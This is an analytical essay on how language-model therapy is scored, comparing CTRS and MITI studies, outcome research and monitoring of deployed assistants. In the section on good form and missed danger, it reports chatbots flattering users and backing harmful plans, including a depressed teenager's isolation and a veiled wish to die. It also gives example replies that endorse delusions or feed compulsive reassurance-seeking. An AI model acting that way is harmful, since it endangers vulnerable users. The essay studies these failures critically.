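Several teams have set up language models to deliver therapy and scored the sessions for skill, using either the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale (CTRS), where 40 of 66 points is the usual pass mark, or the Motivational Interviewing Treatment Integrity code (MITI). Some found the models worse than human therapists, and others found them much better. A high score is hard to interpret for a model, because a therapist who passes has normally also learned things the scale does not test, such as what to do when a client is in danger.

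### Sessions scored on the cognitive therapy scale

Acevedo, Aneja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of ChatGPT-3.5*, asked 75 mental health professionals and trainees to rate two transcripts. According to Psychiatric News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025), one recorded a psychiatrist treating a role-played patient by text for 45 minutes, the other recorded ChatGPT-3.5 doing the same, and the raters did not know that AI was involved. The psychiatrist did better on most items. For setting an agenda, 52% of raters gave the psychiatrist the top score of 6, and 28% gave it to ChatGPT. For guided discovery (using questions to help clients reach their own conclusions), the figures were 24% and 12%.

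The 75 raters scored only one session by the psychiatrist and one by ChatGPT, so their scores can't show how much either would vary from one patient to the next. Most of the raters were also inexperienced. David Gratzer notes in his psychiatry newsletter that 72% were medical or allied health students and 3% were psychiatrists.

In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models* (Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues, 2026), 65 university students with mild or moderate distress each had one 30-minute session of cognitive behavioural therapy with a chatbot. According to Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, a second model monitored the time and the conversation and signalled when the chatbot should move to the next phase. Trained graduate students rated the transcripts, and the chatbot reached the pass mark in 30 of the 65 sessions.

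The team pooled 18 earlier studies of human therapists. The therapists averaged 40.3 points and the chatbot 38.1 after adjustment, a gap of about 0.3 standard deviations. The gap was 0.08 and not statistically significant when the team compared the chatbot with therapists in the six studies it rated high quality. The chatbot scored about half a standard deviation higher than therapists in the five studies rated medium quality. The team used the same chatbot sessions each time, so whether the chatbot scored above or below the therapists depended on which studies it was compared with. The student raters knew they were rating an AI.

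The most favourable results come from Limbic, a company that makes AI for mental health care. In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues, 2026), 227 people had a live text session with a standalone model (GPT-4, Claude, Gemini or Llama 3), one of those models with Limbic's "cognitive layer" added, or a licensed therapist. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the anonymised transcripts on the CTRS without knowing who had conducted each session. Limbic reports that models with the layer scored 43% higher than standalone models and scored higher than the therapists on every dimension. Users rated their sessions with AI about as highly as those with therapists.

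A percentage gain is an awkward way to report a CTRS result because it doesn't show whether the standalone model passed. Rises from 28 to 40 points and from 40 to 57 are both gains of about 43%, but the standalone model fails with 28 points and passes with 40.

Limbic also reports that 74.3% of AI sessions scored above the top tenth of human sessions on one of the clinicians' ratings. The human group seems to have been small. Emora Health's *An AI Outperformed Human Therapists in a Clinical Trial* puts it at six therapists and 26 sessions, but it cites the wrong authors for the study, so these figures need checking. If they are right, the top tenth is two or three sessions.

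The lead authors work for Limbic, according to the newsletter Therapist Brief. Random assignment and blind rating reduce the risk of bias, but they can't correct for a scale that happens to suit the product. The layer takes each session through stages that begin with setting an agenda, according to Emora Health, and the CTRS gives points for setting an agenda. The layer may therefore raise scores partly by giving sessions the structure that earns points on the scale.

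The team also analysed 19,674 transcripts from 8,920 users of Limbic's app, some of whom were seeing a human therapist in Britain's National Health Service. The layer is most active during structured exercises and does little during open conversation. Over about ten weeks, 52% of users with the highest exposure to the layer recovered, compared with 33% of those with lower exposure. People who complete structured exercises may be more motivated or less ill than people who only chat, so the layer may not have caused the difference.

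### Ten models and a patient whose words never change

*Benchmarking Motivational Interviewing Competence of Large Language Models* (Jha, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on two sets of transcripts. One set had 96 teaching examples about alcohol or tobacco, in which an addiction psychiatrist had rewritten the counsellor's lines as well as she could. The other had 34 real sessions with patients. At each of the counsellor's turns, a model read the original conversation up to that point and wrote its own reply. The patient's next words stayed the same whatever the model wrote, and the model never saw its own earlier replies.

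On the teaching examples, eight of the ten models scored at least "fair" on all four of the MITI's main scores. The team then tried three of the best models on the real sessions. Complex reflections made up 39% of the psychiatrist's reflections, just below the fair threshold, and at least 96% of the models'. The psychiatrist made 1.2 reflections per question and the models at least 2.8. When the team ranked the psychiatrist and the three models on each of the 34 sessions, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in 26 and the psychiatrist in 7.

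Reply length probably explains part of the models' lead. The psychiatrist's median reply was 7 words, compared with 27 for Gemini and about 45 for the other two models. A complex reflection takes precedence over a simple one in the same turn, so a long reply is much more likely to be coded as a complex reflection. Jha and colleagues acknowledge that the models' advantage may be a measurement artefact. They note that "yeah" can be the more helpful reply but receives no code. Their ranking penalised long replies but left out the counts for affirming the patient, emphasising autonomy and seeking collaboration. On the teaching examples, the psychiatrist did more of these than any model.

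Because the patient's turns were fixed, the models also never had to deal with the consequences of what they wrote. In one excerpt printed in the study, a patient says that an alcoholic father drank his liquor straight. The psychiatrist asks "No dilution?" and the patient answers "No, nothing." At the same point, Gemini replied that the experience had drawn a clear line for the patient about drinking. After that reply, "No, nothing" reads almost like a rejection.

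Live conversations seem harder. Jha and colleagues cite a study by Oster and colleagues in which GPT-4o held 45-minute conversations with actors. It averaged 2.5 on the technical score and 2.7 on the relational score, both below "fair". Oster's team used a simpler prompt, so the live format may not explain the whole difference.

Two more psychiatrists read three versions of the teaching examples, one by the psychiatrist and two by models, and tried to judge whether each counsellor was human or AI. They were right 56% of the time. Models had written two-thirds of the transcripts, which the two raters knew, so answering "AI" every time would have scored 67%. They labelled 51% of the human versions as AI, compared with 57% of Gemini's and 60% of those by Gemma 3, an open model from Google. They agreed with each other only slightly more than expected by chance (kappa 0.11).

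This is good evidence that the models' wording resembled a counsellor's, but not that they counselled well, because a bad counsellor's transcript would look human too. *Are You Qualified, ChatGPT?* reports a similar result from a mock session of systemic therapy, which focuses on a client's relationships. Most of the supervisors who rated the session took ChatGPT for an early-career clinician, and only one identified it as AI.

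### Why the results conflict

Some of these studies disagree about what models are good at. Herbener and colleagues found their chatbot better than human therapists at general skills such as empathy and collaboration, and worse at specific techniques. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2024) found nearly the opposite. The researchers re-created 27 text sessions held by human peer counsellors, with a model in the counsellor's place. Three licensed psychologists judged that the model kept more closely to the techniques, while the counsellors showed more empathy and collaborated better.

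The comparison groups are a likely reason. The peer counsellors were laypeople with 25 to 40 hours of training, so a model could easily seem to have better technique than they did but might look clumsy next to an experienced therapist.

| Study | AI sessions | Human comparison | Raters | Who scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acevedo and colleagues | One, by ChatGPT-3.5 | One session by a psychiatrist | 75, mostly students, blind | The psychiatrist |
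| Herbener and colleagues | 65, by a chatbot with a second model guiding it | 18 published studies | Graduate students, not blind | Therapists, slightly |
| Rollwage and colleagues | Live, by four models with and without a layer | Licensed therapists, typing | 22 clinicians, blind | Models with the layer |
| Jha and colleagues | Replies to fixed patient turns in 34 real sessions | The psychiatrist in those sessions | A psychiatrist and a psychologist, blind | Models |
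| Iftikhar and colleagues | 27, re-created from human sessions | Lay peer counsellors | Three psychologists | Depends on the skill |

The people AI is compared with vary even more in the wider literature. The systematic review *Generative Large Language Models in Mental Health Care Settings* found ten studies of AI in treatment support. Their comparators included therapists, trainees and primary care physicians, and two had no formal comparator.

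Blinding can't fully remove the differences between raters. Some raters in the study by Acevedo and colleagues remarked that one therapist sounded like an AI program, although nobody had told them to expect one. One of the two MITI coders in the study by Jha and colleagues was the psychiatrist who had written the human lines in the teaching examples, and she may have recognised her own work. Even experts who know what they are looking for may disagree, as the three psychiatrists did about individual AI replies.

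The models also had very different amounts of help. Jha and colleagues tried increasingly detailed prompts until they found one that made models follow the method closely, and Limbic built a system around its models. An assistant someone opens to write an email has neither. Like act profiles, these scores therefore describe a model together with its instructions.

Therapists normally work with their voices and faces, which they can't use when typing. Dolan notes that the CTRS was made for audio or video, so raters may find some interpersonal skills harder to judge from a transcript. Comparing a therapist with a model when both are typing is a fair test of typed therapy, but it may underestimate what the therapist could do in a clinic.

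Finally, models do especially well when raters see single replies. In *Mind Companion* (2026), ten clinicians and a graduate student rated replies by GPT-5.2 and by the original human therapist on scales from 1 to 7. For collaboration, GPT-5.2 averaged 5.41 and the therapist averaged 3.28. *When ELIZA meets therapists* also found that a panel rated ChatGPT's replies to written vignettes above those of therapists. A single reply doesn't have to fit with earlier advice or leave the client room to speak. Iftikhar and colleagues argue that the long, warm replies that win such comparisons can let a model dominate a whole session.

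### From the score to the skill

If better studies settled these disagreements, and a model scored 50 on the CTRS as consistently as a good therapist does, someone might conclude that the model has a good therapist's skill.

1. The items on the scale describe observable behaviour.
2. The model shows that behaviour.
3. In people, the behaviour goes with judgement, training and care about risk.
4. The same holds for a model.

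The first premise is mostly true. A rater can see in a transcript whether the therapist set an agenda or asked for feedback. "Understanding" is harder to observe directly, but raters judge it from what the therapist says. The second premise is an empirical claim, and the studies above support it for some models under some conditions.

The third is plausible mainly because of how therapists are trained. The same courses and supervisors that teach them to set an agenda also teach them to ask about suicide and to refer a client they can't help. Zainab Iftikhar, quoted in *AI Counselors Cross Ethical Lines*, adds that although human therapists also make ethical errors, governing boards and malpractice liability hold them to account. A supervisor who hears a well-run session can therefore guess a good deal about how the therapist would handle one that went wrong, though the guess will sometimes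 be mistaken because a person can perform well in a recorded session and badly elsewhere.

None of this automatically carries over to a model. Developers can train or prompt a model to set agendas without teaching it anything about suicide, and it has no licence that could be revoked. It may still handle risk well because its developers trained it to do that too, but evidence of that has to come from something other than the CTRS score.

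### Measurement invariance

Psychologists have a technical name for what the fourth premise takes for granted. A scale has measurement invariance across two groups if equally skilled members of both groups get the same scores on average. A simple model of one item makes this precise:

item score = τ + λ × skill + error

Here τ is the average score of someone with no skill, and λ is how much the score rises with each unit of skill. Suppose that for therapists τ is 1 and λ is 0.5, so a therapist with a skill of 6 averages 4. If models sound warm whatever their skill, their τ might be 2. With the same λ, a model with a skill of 4 would also average 4, and a rater would wrongly conclude that the model and the therapist were equally skilled. If λ for models were also lower, at 0.1, raising a model's skill from 2 to 8 would add 0.6 points to its average score, while the same improvement in a therapist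 would add 3.

Researchers test for invariance in steps. They check whether the items group together the same way in both populations (configural invariance), then whether λ is the same for each item (metric invariance), and then whether τ is also the same (scalar invariance). Lin (2026) argues in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* that the first two are not enough to compare the average scores of people and models. For whole-number ratings, such as the 0 to 6 of a CTRS item, the equivalent of scalar invariance is threshold invariance, which means that moving from a 3 to a 4 takes the same amount of skill in both groups.

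Lin, who first made this argument in 2025, wrote mainly about models that take psychological tests themselves. Lin's examples include a model that agreed with both "I am an introvert" and "I am an extrovert", and GPT-4, whose accuracy on a test of reasoning about other people's beliefs fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was on a box instead of in it. A human observer fills in the CTRS, so a model can't spoil it by giving contradictory answers about itself. But the requirement for comparing scores applies no matter who fills in the form. The box example also suggests checking whether a model's competence score stays the same when a client's problem is slightly reworded.

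The MITI results give some reason to doubt that invariance holds. The percentage of complex reflections is meant to separate fair practice from good, but the three models that Jha and colleagues tested on real sessions all scored 96% or more, so the measure could hardly distinguish between them. Most of the models also made few affirmations or statements about autonomy. If therapists who make the most complex reflections also tend to make more of these statements, the items group together differently in models. A proper test would need several hundred sessions from therapists and from models, with the same raters and similar clients. The 26 human sessions in the Limbic study would be far too few.

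A difference in profile is not enough to reject invariance. The chatbot in the study by Herbener and colleagues did well on empathy and poorly on technique, but it may have had more of one skill than the other. To find out, researchers would need evidence of skill that does not come from the scale.

### Good form and missed danger

A model can give replies in the right form without following what the client is saying. In the excerpt about the alcoholic father, Gemma restated the patient's anger and helplessness in three replies in a row, even though the patient had moved on to what time of day the father drank and how. Each reply would probably earn credit as a reflection. The repetition is partly due to the study's design, which gave Gemma no way to detect it, but the scoring would not have penalised it much.

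Flattering the user can even raise a model's score. Gratzer's newsletter describes a 2025 study in which the psychiatrist Andrew Clark posed as troubled teenagers and asked ten chatbots to support harmful or unwise plans. The chatbots did so in 19 of 60 cases, and nine of the ten supported a depressed girl who wanted to stay in her room for a month. A reply such as "It took courage to work out what you need, and it's your decision" could count as both affirming and emphasising autonomy, which are good practice under the MITI. Herbener told Dolan that assessing chatbots may require entirely new methods because models tend to affirm users too much.

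Neither scale has a separate item for flattery, making a client dependent or missing danger. Dependence may not be visible in a single session, since it shows in how often someone returns and whom they stop talking to. A rater can lower other scores when a therapist misses danger, but this may have little effect on the total. If a session would otherwise score 46 on the CTRS, and the rater cuts "understanding" from 5 to 1 because the therapist ignored a hint of suicide, the session still passes with 42.

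Such hints can be indirect. Three of Clark's chatbots supported a girl's wish to join her AI friends in eternity, and Gratzer notes that the chatbots may not have recognised this as a euphemism for suicide. Or suppose a user tells an assistant that they have given their dog to their sister, so everything is sorted now. The assistant could reply, "You've made sure the one you love is safe, and that's a relief", which is a fluent complex reflection. A therapist might know that people sometimes give away a pet before a suicide attempt, and ask directly about suicide.

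Some researchers already assess harm separately. The clinicians in the Limbic study compared the AI systems on avoiding harm to patients as well as on structure, and *TherapyGym* (2026) evaluates therapy chatbots for clinical fidelity and safety. To test the fourth premise directly, researchers could plant the same hints of danger in sessions with therapists and with models, have raters score the sessions with those passages removed, and check which therapists and models had noticed the hints. If therapists with higher scores noticed more of them and models with higher scores did not, the score would be evidence of care about risk only in people.

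### Judging the conduct alone

Someone who wants to use these scales on models can reply that none of this matters to the client. A driving examiner passes people who drive safely, whatever they are thinking. If a model says what a skilled therapist would say, including when a client hints at suicide, it seems unfair to mark it down for lacking a therapist's training. Supervisors can't fully know what therapists think and feel either, and have always had to rely on what they can hear.

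This reply is right about the sessions that raters have scored. A researcher can report that a model's conduct met the CTRS standard in 30 of 65 sessions without taking any view on whether the model understands people. The reply also makes the third and fourth premises unnecessary, but without them no one can predict from an ordinary session how the model would behave in a crisis. Even the driving examiner relies on such a prediction, because a test on dry roads is evidence of how a person will drive on ice only if people's skills carry over.

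Researchers can often test a model directly instead of predicting its behavior from a skill score. They can run it through a thousand staged crises, more than any therapist could sit through, wording the hint of danger differently each time and placing it in conversations about emails or spreadsheets. The developer would have to repeat the tests after changing the model or its instructions.

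## Whether coded acts predict change in the person

Coded measures, such as a therapist's skill score or the number of reflections in a session, can identify conversations that have a therapeutic effect only if they predict a change in symptoms or functioning. Clients have little reason to care about these measures unless people improve more after sessions that score higher. Researchers have tested for this link in human therapy for decades.

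### Adherence, competence and outcome

In 2010, Webb, DeRubeis and Barber pooled results from 32 samples of adult clients. Adherence had a correlation of 0.02 with outcome and competence a correlation of 0.07, and neither was statistically significant. Competence accounted for about 0.5% of the variation in outcome (the square of 0.07). The correlation between competence and outcome was even weaker in studies that controlled for the therapeutic alliance.

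Power, Noble and colleagues (2022), in *Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes*, updated this work with 62 studies and again found no link between adherence and outcome. Competence had a correlation of 0.17 with outcome, explaining about 3% of the variation, but only in studies that ignored which clients shared a therapist. Clients who share a therapist are not independent evidence, so those studies can make a link look more certain than it is.

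Power and colleagues suggest that some early studies found nothing because they counted particular acts or used generic checklists, whereas later studies rated how well therapists delivered a specific treatment. If they are right, the evidence is weakest for act counts and generic checklists, which are the easiest measures to apply to an assistant.

Therapy by text has since produced much larger datasets. In *Quantifying the Association Between Psychotherapy Content and Clinical Outcomes Using Deep Learning*, Ewbank, Cummins and colleagues (2020) studied 14,899 patients in England who had cognitive behavioural therapy through the company Ieso. A program classified everything the therapists typed, using 24 categories. Before each session, patients completed the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, and the GAD-7, an anxiety questionnaire scored from 0 to 21.

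Patients were more likely to improve when therapists used more "change methods", with an odds ratio of 1.11, which would raise a 50% chance of improving to about 53%. The American Psychiatric Association's *Using Artificial Intelligence to Improve Psychotherapy Outcomes* lists teaching coping skills and explaining the illness among these methods. Reviewing homework was also associated with improvement. Talk unrelated to therapy had an odds ratio of 0.89, which would lower a 50% chance of improving to about 47%.

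With so many patients, these links are unlikely to be due to chance, but they may not be causal. A patient who is recovering may find it easier to do homework, which gives the therapist more to review. IEEE EMBS, a biomedical engineering society, notes that the Ieso researchers also examined praise and discussion of perceived change, and therapists have more opportunity for both when a patient is already better. All the authors worked for Ieso.

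*Mental Health Counseling From Conversational Content With Transformer-Based Machine Learning* (Imel, Tanana and colleagues, 2024) analysed 20.6 million messages between 166,644 clients of the text-therapy company Talkspace and their therapists. Together, the therapists' acts and the topics discussed accounted for about 21% of the variation in clients' satisfaction (a correlation of 0.46) and 18% in how many weeks they stayed (0.43), but only 2% in change in depression (0.13). A company that chose its assistant's acts by user satisfaction could therefore end up with acts that have little to do with recovery.

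Acts may also affect the conversation more than they affect the person in the weeks after it. An earlier version of the study by Chen and colleagues, *Empirical Modeling of Therapist–Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), reports that clients disclosed more when therapists showed more empathy and explored more. Disclosure is visible in a transcript, but it is at best a step towards feeling better.

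### Why acts are not like doses of a drug

Stiles and Shapiro (1994), in *Disabuse of the Drug Metaphor*, criticised the assumption behind most of this research that verbal acts in therapy work like drugs. If interpretation did, clients who received more of it should improve more. They compared five kinds of verbal act with three symptom measures in 39 clients, most of them depressed, and did not find the expected correlations. They took this as a reason to doubt the drug comparison, because therapists adjust what they do to each client.

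*Responsiveness in Psychotherapy* (Stiles, Honos-Webb and Surko, 1998) calls this adjustment "responsiveness." In its example, a therapist suggested to Rhoda, a student with anorexia, that her mother was overreacting to her, much as Rhoda had overreacted to her family by refusing to eat. Rhoda fell silent and then tried to change the subject. The therapist softened the interpretation and began to agree that Rhoda had too much to do at home. A coder would count an interpretation followed by support, but how much of each the therapist gave depended on how Rhoda reacted.

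*The Responsiveness Problem in Psychotherapy* (Kramer and Stiles, 2015) explains how a helpful act can appear not to help. Clients with little insight may need to hear an interpretation several times in different words, and may still end treatment worse off than clients who needed to hear it only once. The invented figures below assume that each interpretation lowers a client's depression score by half a point. One therapist gives many interpretations to the clients who need them, and the other gives fewer.

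| Client | Fall in score without interpretations | Generous therapist: interpretations | Generous therapist: total fall | Sparing therapist: interpretations | Sparing therapist: total fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| C | 4 | 10 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| D | 4 | 12 | 10 | 8 | 8 |

With the generous therapist, the correlation between interpretations and improvement is exactly 0, even though interpretations produced more than half of the improvement in clients C and D. With the sparing therapist, the correlation is −0.80. Two more interpretations would have lowered any of these clients' scores by another point, but a researcher might conclude from the negative correlation that interpretations do harm.

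This argument shows that a helpful act can have zero correlation with outcome, but a useless act would have the same correlation. Experiments that compare a treatment with and without one of its components are better evidence. *Where Oh Where Are the Specific Ingredients?* (Ahn and Wampold, 2001) pooled 27 such studies and found that the difference was not significantly above zero. That counts against the idea that particular techniques are essential. But Kramer and Stiles argue that responsiveness also blurs differences in trials, because therapists help a struggling client with whatever their approach still allows, such as asking better questions when they may not offer interpretations.

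Comparing therapists partly avoids the problem, because a therapist's average over many clients depends less on any one client's needs. In *Association of Machine Learning Rated Supportive Counseling Skills with Psychotherapy Outcome*, Zhang, Goldberg and colleagues used a program to code 2,974 sessions that 48 therapists held with 610 clients at a university counselling centre. Therapists who used more reflections and open questions had clients with fewer symptoms at the end of treatment. But among clients of the same therapist, those who received more of these acts did no better than the others.

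That is roughly what one would expect if the acts help and therapists adjust them to each client, but it could also happen if therapists who reflect a lot are better in other ways. The differences were small. One standard deviation more reflection was associated with about 0.09 standard deviations fewer symptoms. The program's empathy scores did not predict outcome, perhaps because they barely varied between clients.

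### The Ash pilot

*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* is the most detailed attempt to connect an AI system's acts with its users' symptoms. It followed 299 American adults who used the therapy chatbot Ash. The team recruited them through advertisements on Meta's platforms and excluded people with psychotic disorders, severe addiction or active suicidal thoughts. All participants scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or the GAD-7 at the start and completed at least one later questionnaire.

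Average depression scores fell from 15.5 to 10.2 by week 10, and anxiety scores from 13.1 to 9.4. Those are falls of 0.93 and 0.79 standard deviations, which researchers would usually call large. Among those who answered after a year, the averages were still about as low. But when the team grouped participants by how they changed over time, it labelled 57.2% non-responders, while 37.1% improved and 5.7% improved rapidly.

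The study had no control group, so nobody knows how much of this change Ash caused. About a quarter of participants were also seeing a therapist, and more than a third were taking psychiatric medication. Only 159 of the 299 participants supplied scores at week 10. Three of the five authors are current or former employees of Slingshot AI, which makes Ash. Another holds advisor shares in the company, and the fifth has received a research grant from it.

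Participants rated their alliance with Ash at an average of 3.96 out of 5 after six weeks. Those who rated it higher at week 2 had fewer symptoms at week 6. Some may have already felt better at week 2 and liked Ash for that reason.

Time spent with Ash can be a misleading sign of benefit. Among participants who improved, heavier use in a given fortnight went with a larger fall in depression, but among non-responders it went with a less favourable change. Perhaps the non-responders turned to Ash more when they felt worse. The team defined the groups by participants' symptoms, so the comparison is also partly circular.

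To code the conversations, the team had a language model describe what Ash did in 606 of them and sort the 37,453 descriptions into categories. Ten categories were families of clinical technique, and an eleventh covered things like greetings and logistics. The team then used classifiers to detect each category in segments of six Ash turns.

| Technique family | Share of segments | More common in users who began with |
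|---|---|---|
| Empathic validation | 97.1% | No clear link |
| Collaborative process (agreeing on focus or pace) | 51.6% | More depression |
| Cognitive reappraisal (examining a thought) | 45.5% | No clear link |
| Pattern identification | 39.4% | No clear link |
| Behavioural activation (planning activities) | 31.5% | No clear link |
| Experiential and metaphor | 17.8% | More depression |
| Psychoeducation | 16.1% | No clear link |
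| Communication coaching | 13.4% | No clear link |
| Support mobilisation (turning to other people) | 7.8% | More depression |
| Grounding and emotion regulation | 5.9% | More anxiety |

These rates cannot be compared with act profiles that count single turns. An act that occurred at random in 10% of turns would appear in 47% of six-turn segments.

Three clinical psychologists judged whether one named technique was present in each of 55 excerpts. A majority agreed with the classifiers on 41 of the 44 excerpts where the technique had been detected and on all 11 where it had not. This is encouraging, but 33 of the 44 detections were high-confidence, and the classifiers had rated the technique very unlikely in all 11 negatives. All three psychologists and the classifier agreed on only 31 of the 55 excerpts. The team also warns that its estimate for experiential techniques is the least reliable,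 because the classifiers overestimated how common those techniques were.

Ash had no access to the questionnaires, so it must have picked up differences in severity from what people wrote. For each standard deviation of depression at the start, or about five points on the PHQ-9, the odds of support mobilisation in a segment were 29% higher. More depressed people received more clinical techniques throughout, perhaps because they talked more about their problems, but Ash did not detectably use more techniques when a particular person got worse. One would expect a good therapist to respond both to how depressed a person is and to whether they are getting worse.

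The supplement to the pilot also tested whether a person's depression or anxiety was lower at the end of fortnights in which Ash had used more of a technique than in that person's other fortnights. No such link remained after correction for the number of tests, a result the main text does not mention. This is weak evidence against the techniques, because there were only three fortnights per person, and if Ash adjusted its techniques to how the person was doing, that could hide a benefit. The test also left out validation, because Ash did it almost all the time. So the pilot gives no good reason to think that receiving more of any technique made a user improve more.

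### What randomised trials add

A randomised trial can show that a chatbot caused an improvement, because participants are randomly assigned to use it or not. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) reports that Therabot was the first mental health chatbot built on generative AI to show clinical results in a published trial. Michael Heinz and Nicholas Jacobson developed Therabot at Dartmouth College, and Heinz was also the trial's first author.

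ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a larger trial, which randomly assigned 995 university students in distress to an AI programme, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. After 12 weeks, the AI group's anxiety scores on the GAD-7 were 2.17 points lower than the therapy group's and 2.15 points lower than the waiting list's. Most of the difference remained three months later. The AI group's depression scores on the PHQ-9 were also 1.99 points lower than the waiting list's, but post-traumatic symptoms did not differ significantly between the groups.

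The two anxiety figures are almost identical, so the group therapy that this programme outperformed did no better than waiting. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence that the programme reduced students' anxiety, but it provides little evidence of how the programme compares with effective therapy.

Neither trial can show which acts helped, because everyone in an AI group received a whole product, with its questions, exercises, reminders and novelty. Within the AI group of the larger trial, students who reported a stronger alliance used the programme more, and those who used it more improved more. The trial randomised which students got the AI programme, but not how strong their alliance was or how much they used it, so these associations have the same weakness as the Ash pilot. The link between Limbic's "cognitive layer" and recovery also has this weakness.

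### When the same act does harm

The same act can also have different effects on different people. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks an assistant whether they could have left the gas on, although they have checked it four times. The assistant replies that four checks are plenty and that the house is safe. The user feels relieved, and so learns to ask again the next time the doubt returns. Therapists who treat the disorder usually help people tolerate the doubt without checking or asking. The same reply could simply be kind to a user without the disorder who worries once about the gas.

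Validation has a similar problem. If a user says that the neighbours are broadcasting their thoughts, "That must be frightening" acknowledges the fear, but "You're right to be on your guard" endorses what may be a delusion and could strengthen it. Many coders would label both as validation. The definition used for Ash groups validation with praise and encouragement and doesn't separate support for a feeling from support for a belief, so a higher validation rate could mean more comfort or more harm.

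Even the breathing exercise in the email example can sometimes do harm. Some cognitive therapists avoid such exercises when treating panic disorder because a client may come to believe that only the breathing prevented a heart attack, and so never learn that the racing heart wasn't dangerous.

Developers have begun to test for these harms in simulations. The Ash team used a benchmark called SIM-VAIL, in which one model plays a user with a condition such as psychosis or obsessive-compulsive disorder who wants something specific from the chatbot, for example reassurance or agreement with a harmful belief. Another model scores the conversation on 39 dimensions. On the pilot's summary score, where lower is safer, Ash averaged 1.39 and the median of nine widely used models was 4.48. The Ash team tested its own model, without the app's safeguards. The scores measure what a chatbot writes, so they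 don't show how often real users come to harm.

The time of measurement also matters. A researcher who asked the user with the gas worry to rate their anxiety five minutes after the reply would probably record an improvement, but a count of their stove checks over the next two months might show the opposite. An average over all users can also hide harm to some of them. If reassurance lowered the anxiety scores of 90 users by one point and raised those of ten by nine points, the average effect would be zero.

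### Experiments that vary the acts

Researchers could avoid much of this uncertainty by randomly assigning which acts an assistant uses. Zhang and colleagues suggest something similar for human therapists, using software that nudges them during a session to use or avoid a particular act. This should be easier with an assistant, which can follow a different instruction for each user. In the experiment by Baldo and colleagues, the model had to choose a therapeutic move before each reply, and an experimenter could randomly restrict that choice.

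For example, 1,200 consenting adults with mild or moderate anxiety could use the same assistant for six weeks. Researchers would randomly assign each person to a version that did or didn't teach coping skills and, separately, to one that used many reflections or few. This would create four groups of 300, and researchers would test each feature by comparing 600 people with the other 600. A comparison of that size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.16 standard deviations, or roughly one point on the PHQ-9 if scores varied as much as they did in the Ash pilot at six weeks. Participants would complete the questionnaires at the start, after six weeks and several months later.

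Coders who don't know which group each conversation came from would have to check that the assistant followed its instructions. A model that stops teaching skills may give more reassurance instead, and then the groups would differ in both acts. Researchers should also compare all users in the groups they were randomly assigned to, whatever the assistant actually did. If they regrouped users by how many skills the assistant taught them, the users' needs would affect the comparison again.

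Such an experiment would show whether more of an act helps on average, but the responsiveness argument is mainly about timing. To test timing, researchers could pair users and have the assistant offer one member of each pair a breathing exercise whenever it judged that the person needed one. The other member would receive the same number at random points. If the first group improved more, the benefit would depend on when the assistant acted, which a count of exercises would not measure.

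Researchers could not ethically randomize whether someone receives a response to suicidal thoughts. People with psychosis or compulsive checking would need clinical supervision in any test of validation or reassurance. Symptoms would also be hard to measure in ordinary assistant users, because many come for help with tasks such as writing an email and have never filled in a symptom questionnaire. Asking them to fill one in every fortnight would suggest to them that the conversation was about their mental health, which could change both what they write and how they use the replies.

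## Monitoring a deployed general assistant

A company that runs an assistant usually has only its users' conversations, whereas an experimenter can also ask volunteers about their symptoms. The company can still apply coding schemes to these conversations, for example to estimate how much therapy-like conversation occurs, compare two versions of the model, trigger a safeguard in a live chat, or show a regulator that it complies with the law. It needs a fixed rule for what counts as "therapy-like", such as the assistant performing at least two therapeutic acts in response to the user's own distress.

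A coder that is good enough for one of these purposes can be useless for another, because different mistakes do the damage.

| Use | Costliest mistake | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating how much occurs | Flagging ordinary conversations | Nearly all conversations are ordinary, so even a low error rate among them adds up |
| Comparing versions | Making more errors on one version than on the other | The difference looks like a change in the assistant |
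| Triggering a safeguard | Missing someone in danger | A needless message about a crisis line costs little by comparison |
| Showing compliance | Missing conversations that count against the company | The company benefits from the miss, so it has little reason to look for it |

A live safeguard should respond mainly to what the user writes, rather than to the assistant's therapeutic acts. An assistant might reflect a user's worry about a meeting, for example, when the user has no need for a crisis line. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a router that sends the parts of a conversation showing acute distress to models that OpenAI expects to handle them better. Users may not notice a needless transfer, so the company can accept far more false alarms than it could if each one ended the conversation or alerted the police.

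Finding no violations in a sample does not prove compliance. If auditors read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find none in which the assistant claims to be a therapist, they can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 0.1%. That would still allow about a million such claims in every billion conversations. A low rate of therapeutic acts would not settle a case under the state laws either.

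### From a sample to a published rate

To estimate a rate, a company has to sample conversations, screen them, code them, have clinicians audit the codes, correct for errors and report the result. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) is a useful example of most of these steps because the company published its prompts and checks in the *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025).

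The sample should be random, because conversations users report or complain about are unusual. Anthropic drew 4,459,238 conversations at random from free and Pro accounts over 13 days in April 2025.

Screening conversations first avoids having to code every one in full. Anthropic used Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, to identify conversations mainly meant to produce content, such as a work document or a cover letter, and discarded them because the user was treating Claude as a tool. The conversation about the email to a manager would probably have been discarded too, even though it included a breathing exercise. This screen is reasonable for a study of emotional conversations, but a company looking for therapeutic acts would miss support given during a task.

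Later steps cannot recover a conversation that the screen rejected. If the screen keeps 80% of the relevant conversations and the coder finds 90% of those, the company finds only 72%. Clinicians should therefore read some of the rejected conversations too. Suppose the screen rejects 950,000 out of a million, and clinicians read 1,000 of these and find five that it should have kept. The best estimate is that the screen missed 4,750, but the true number could plausibly be between 1,500 and 11,000.

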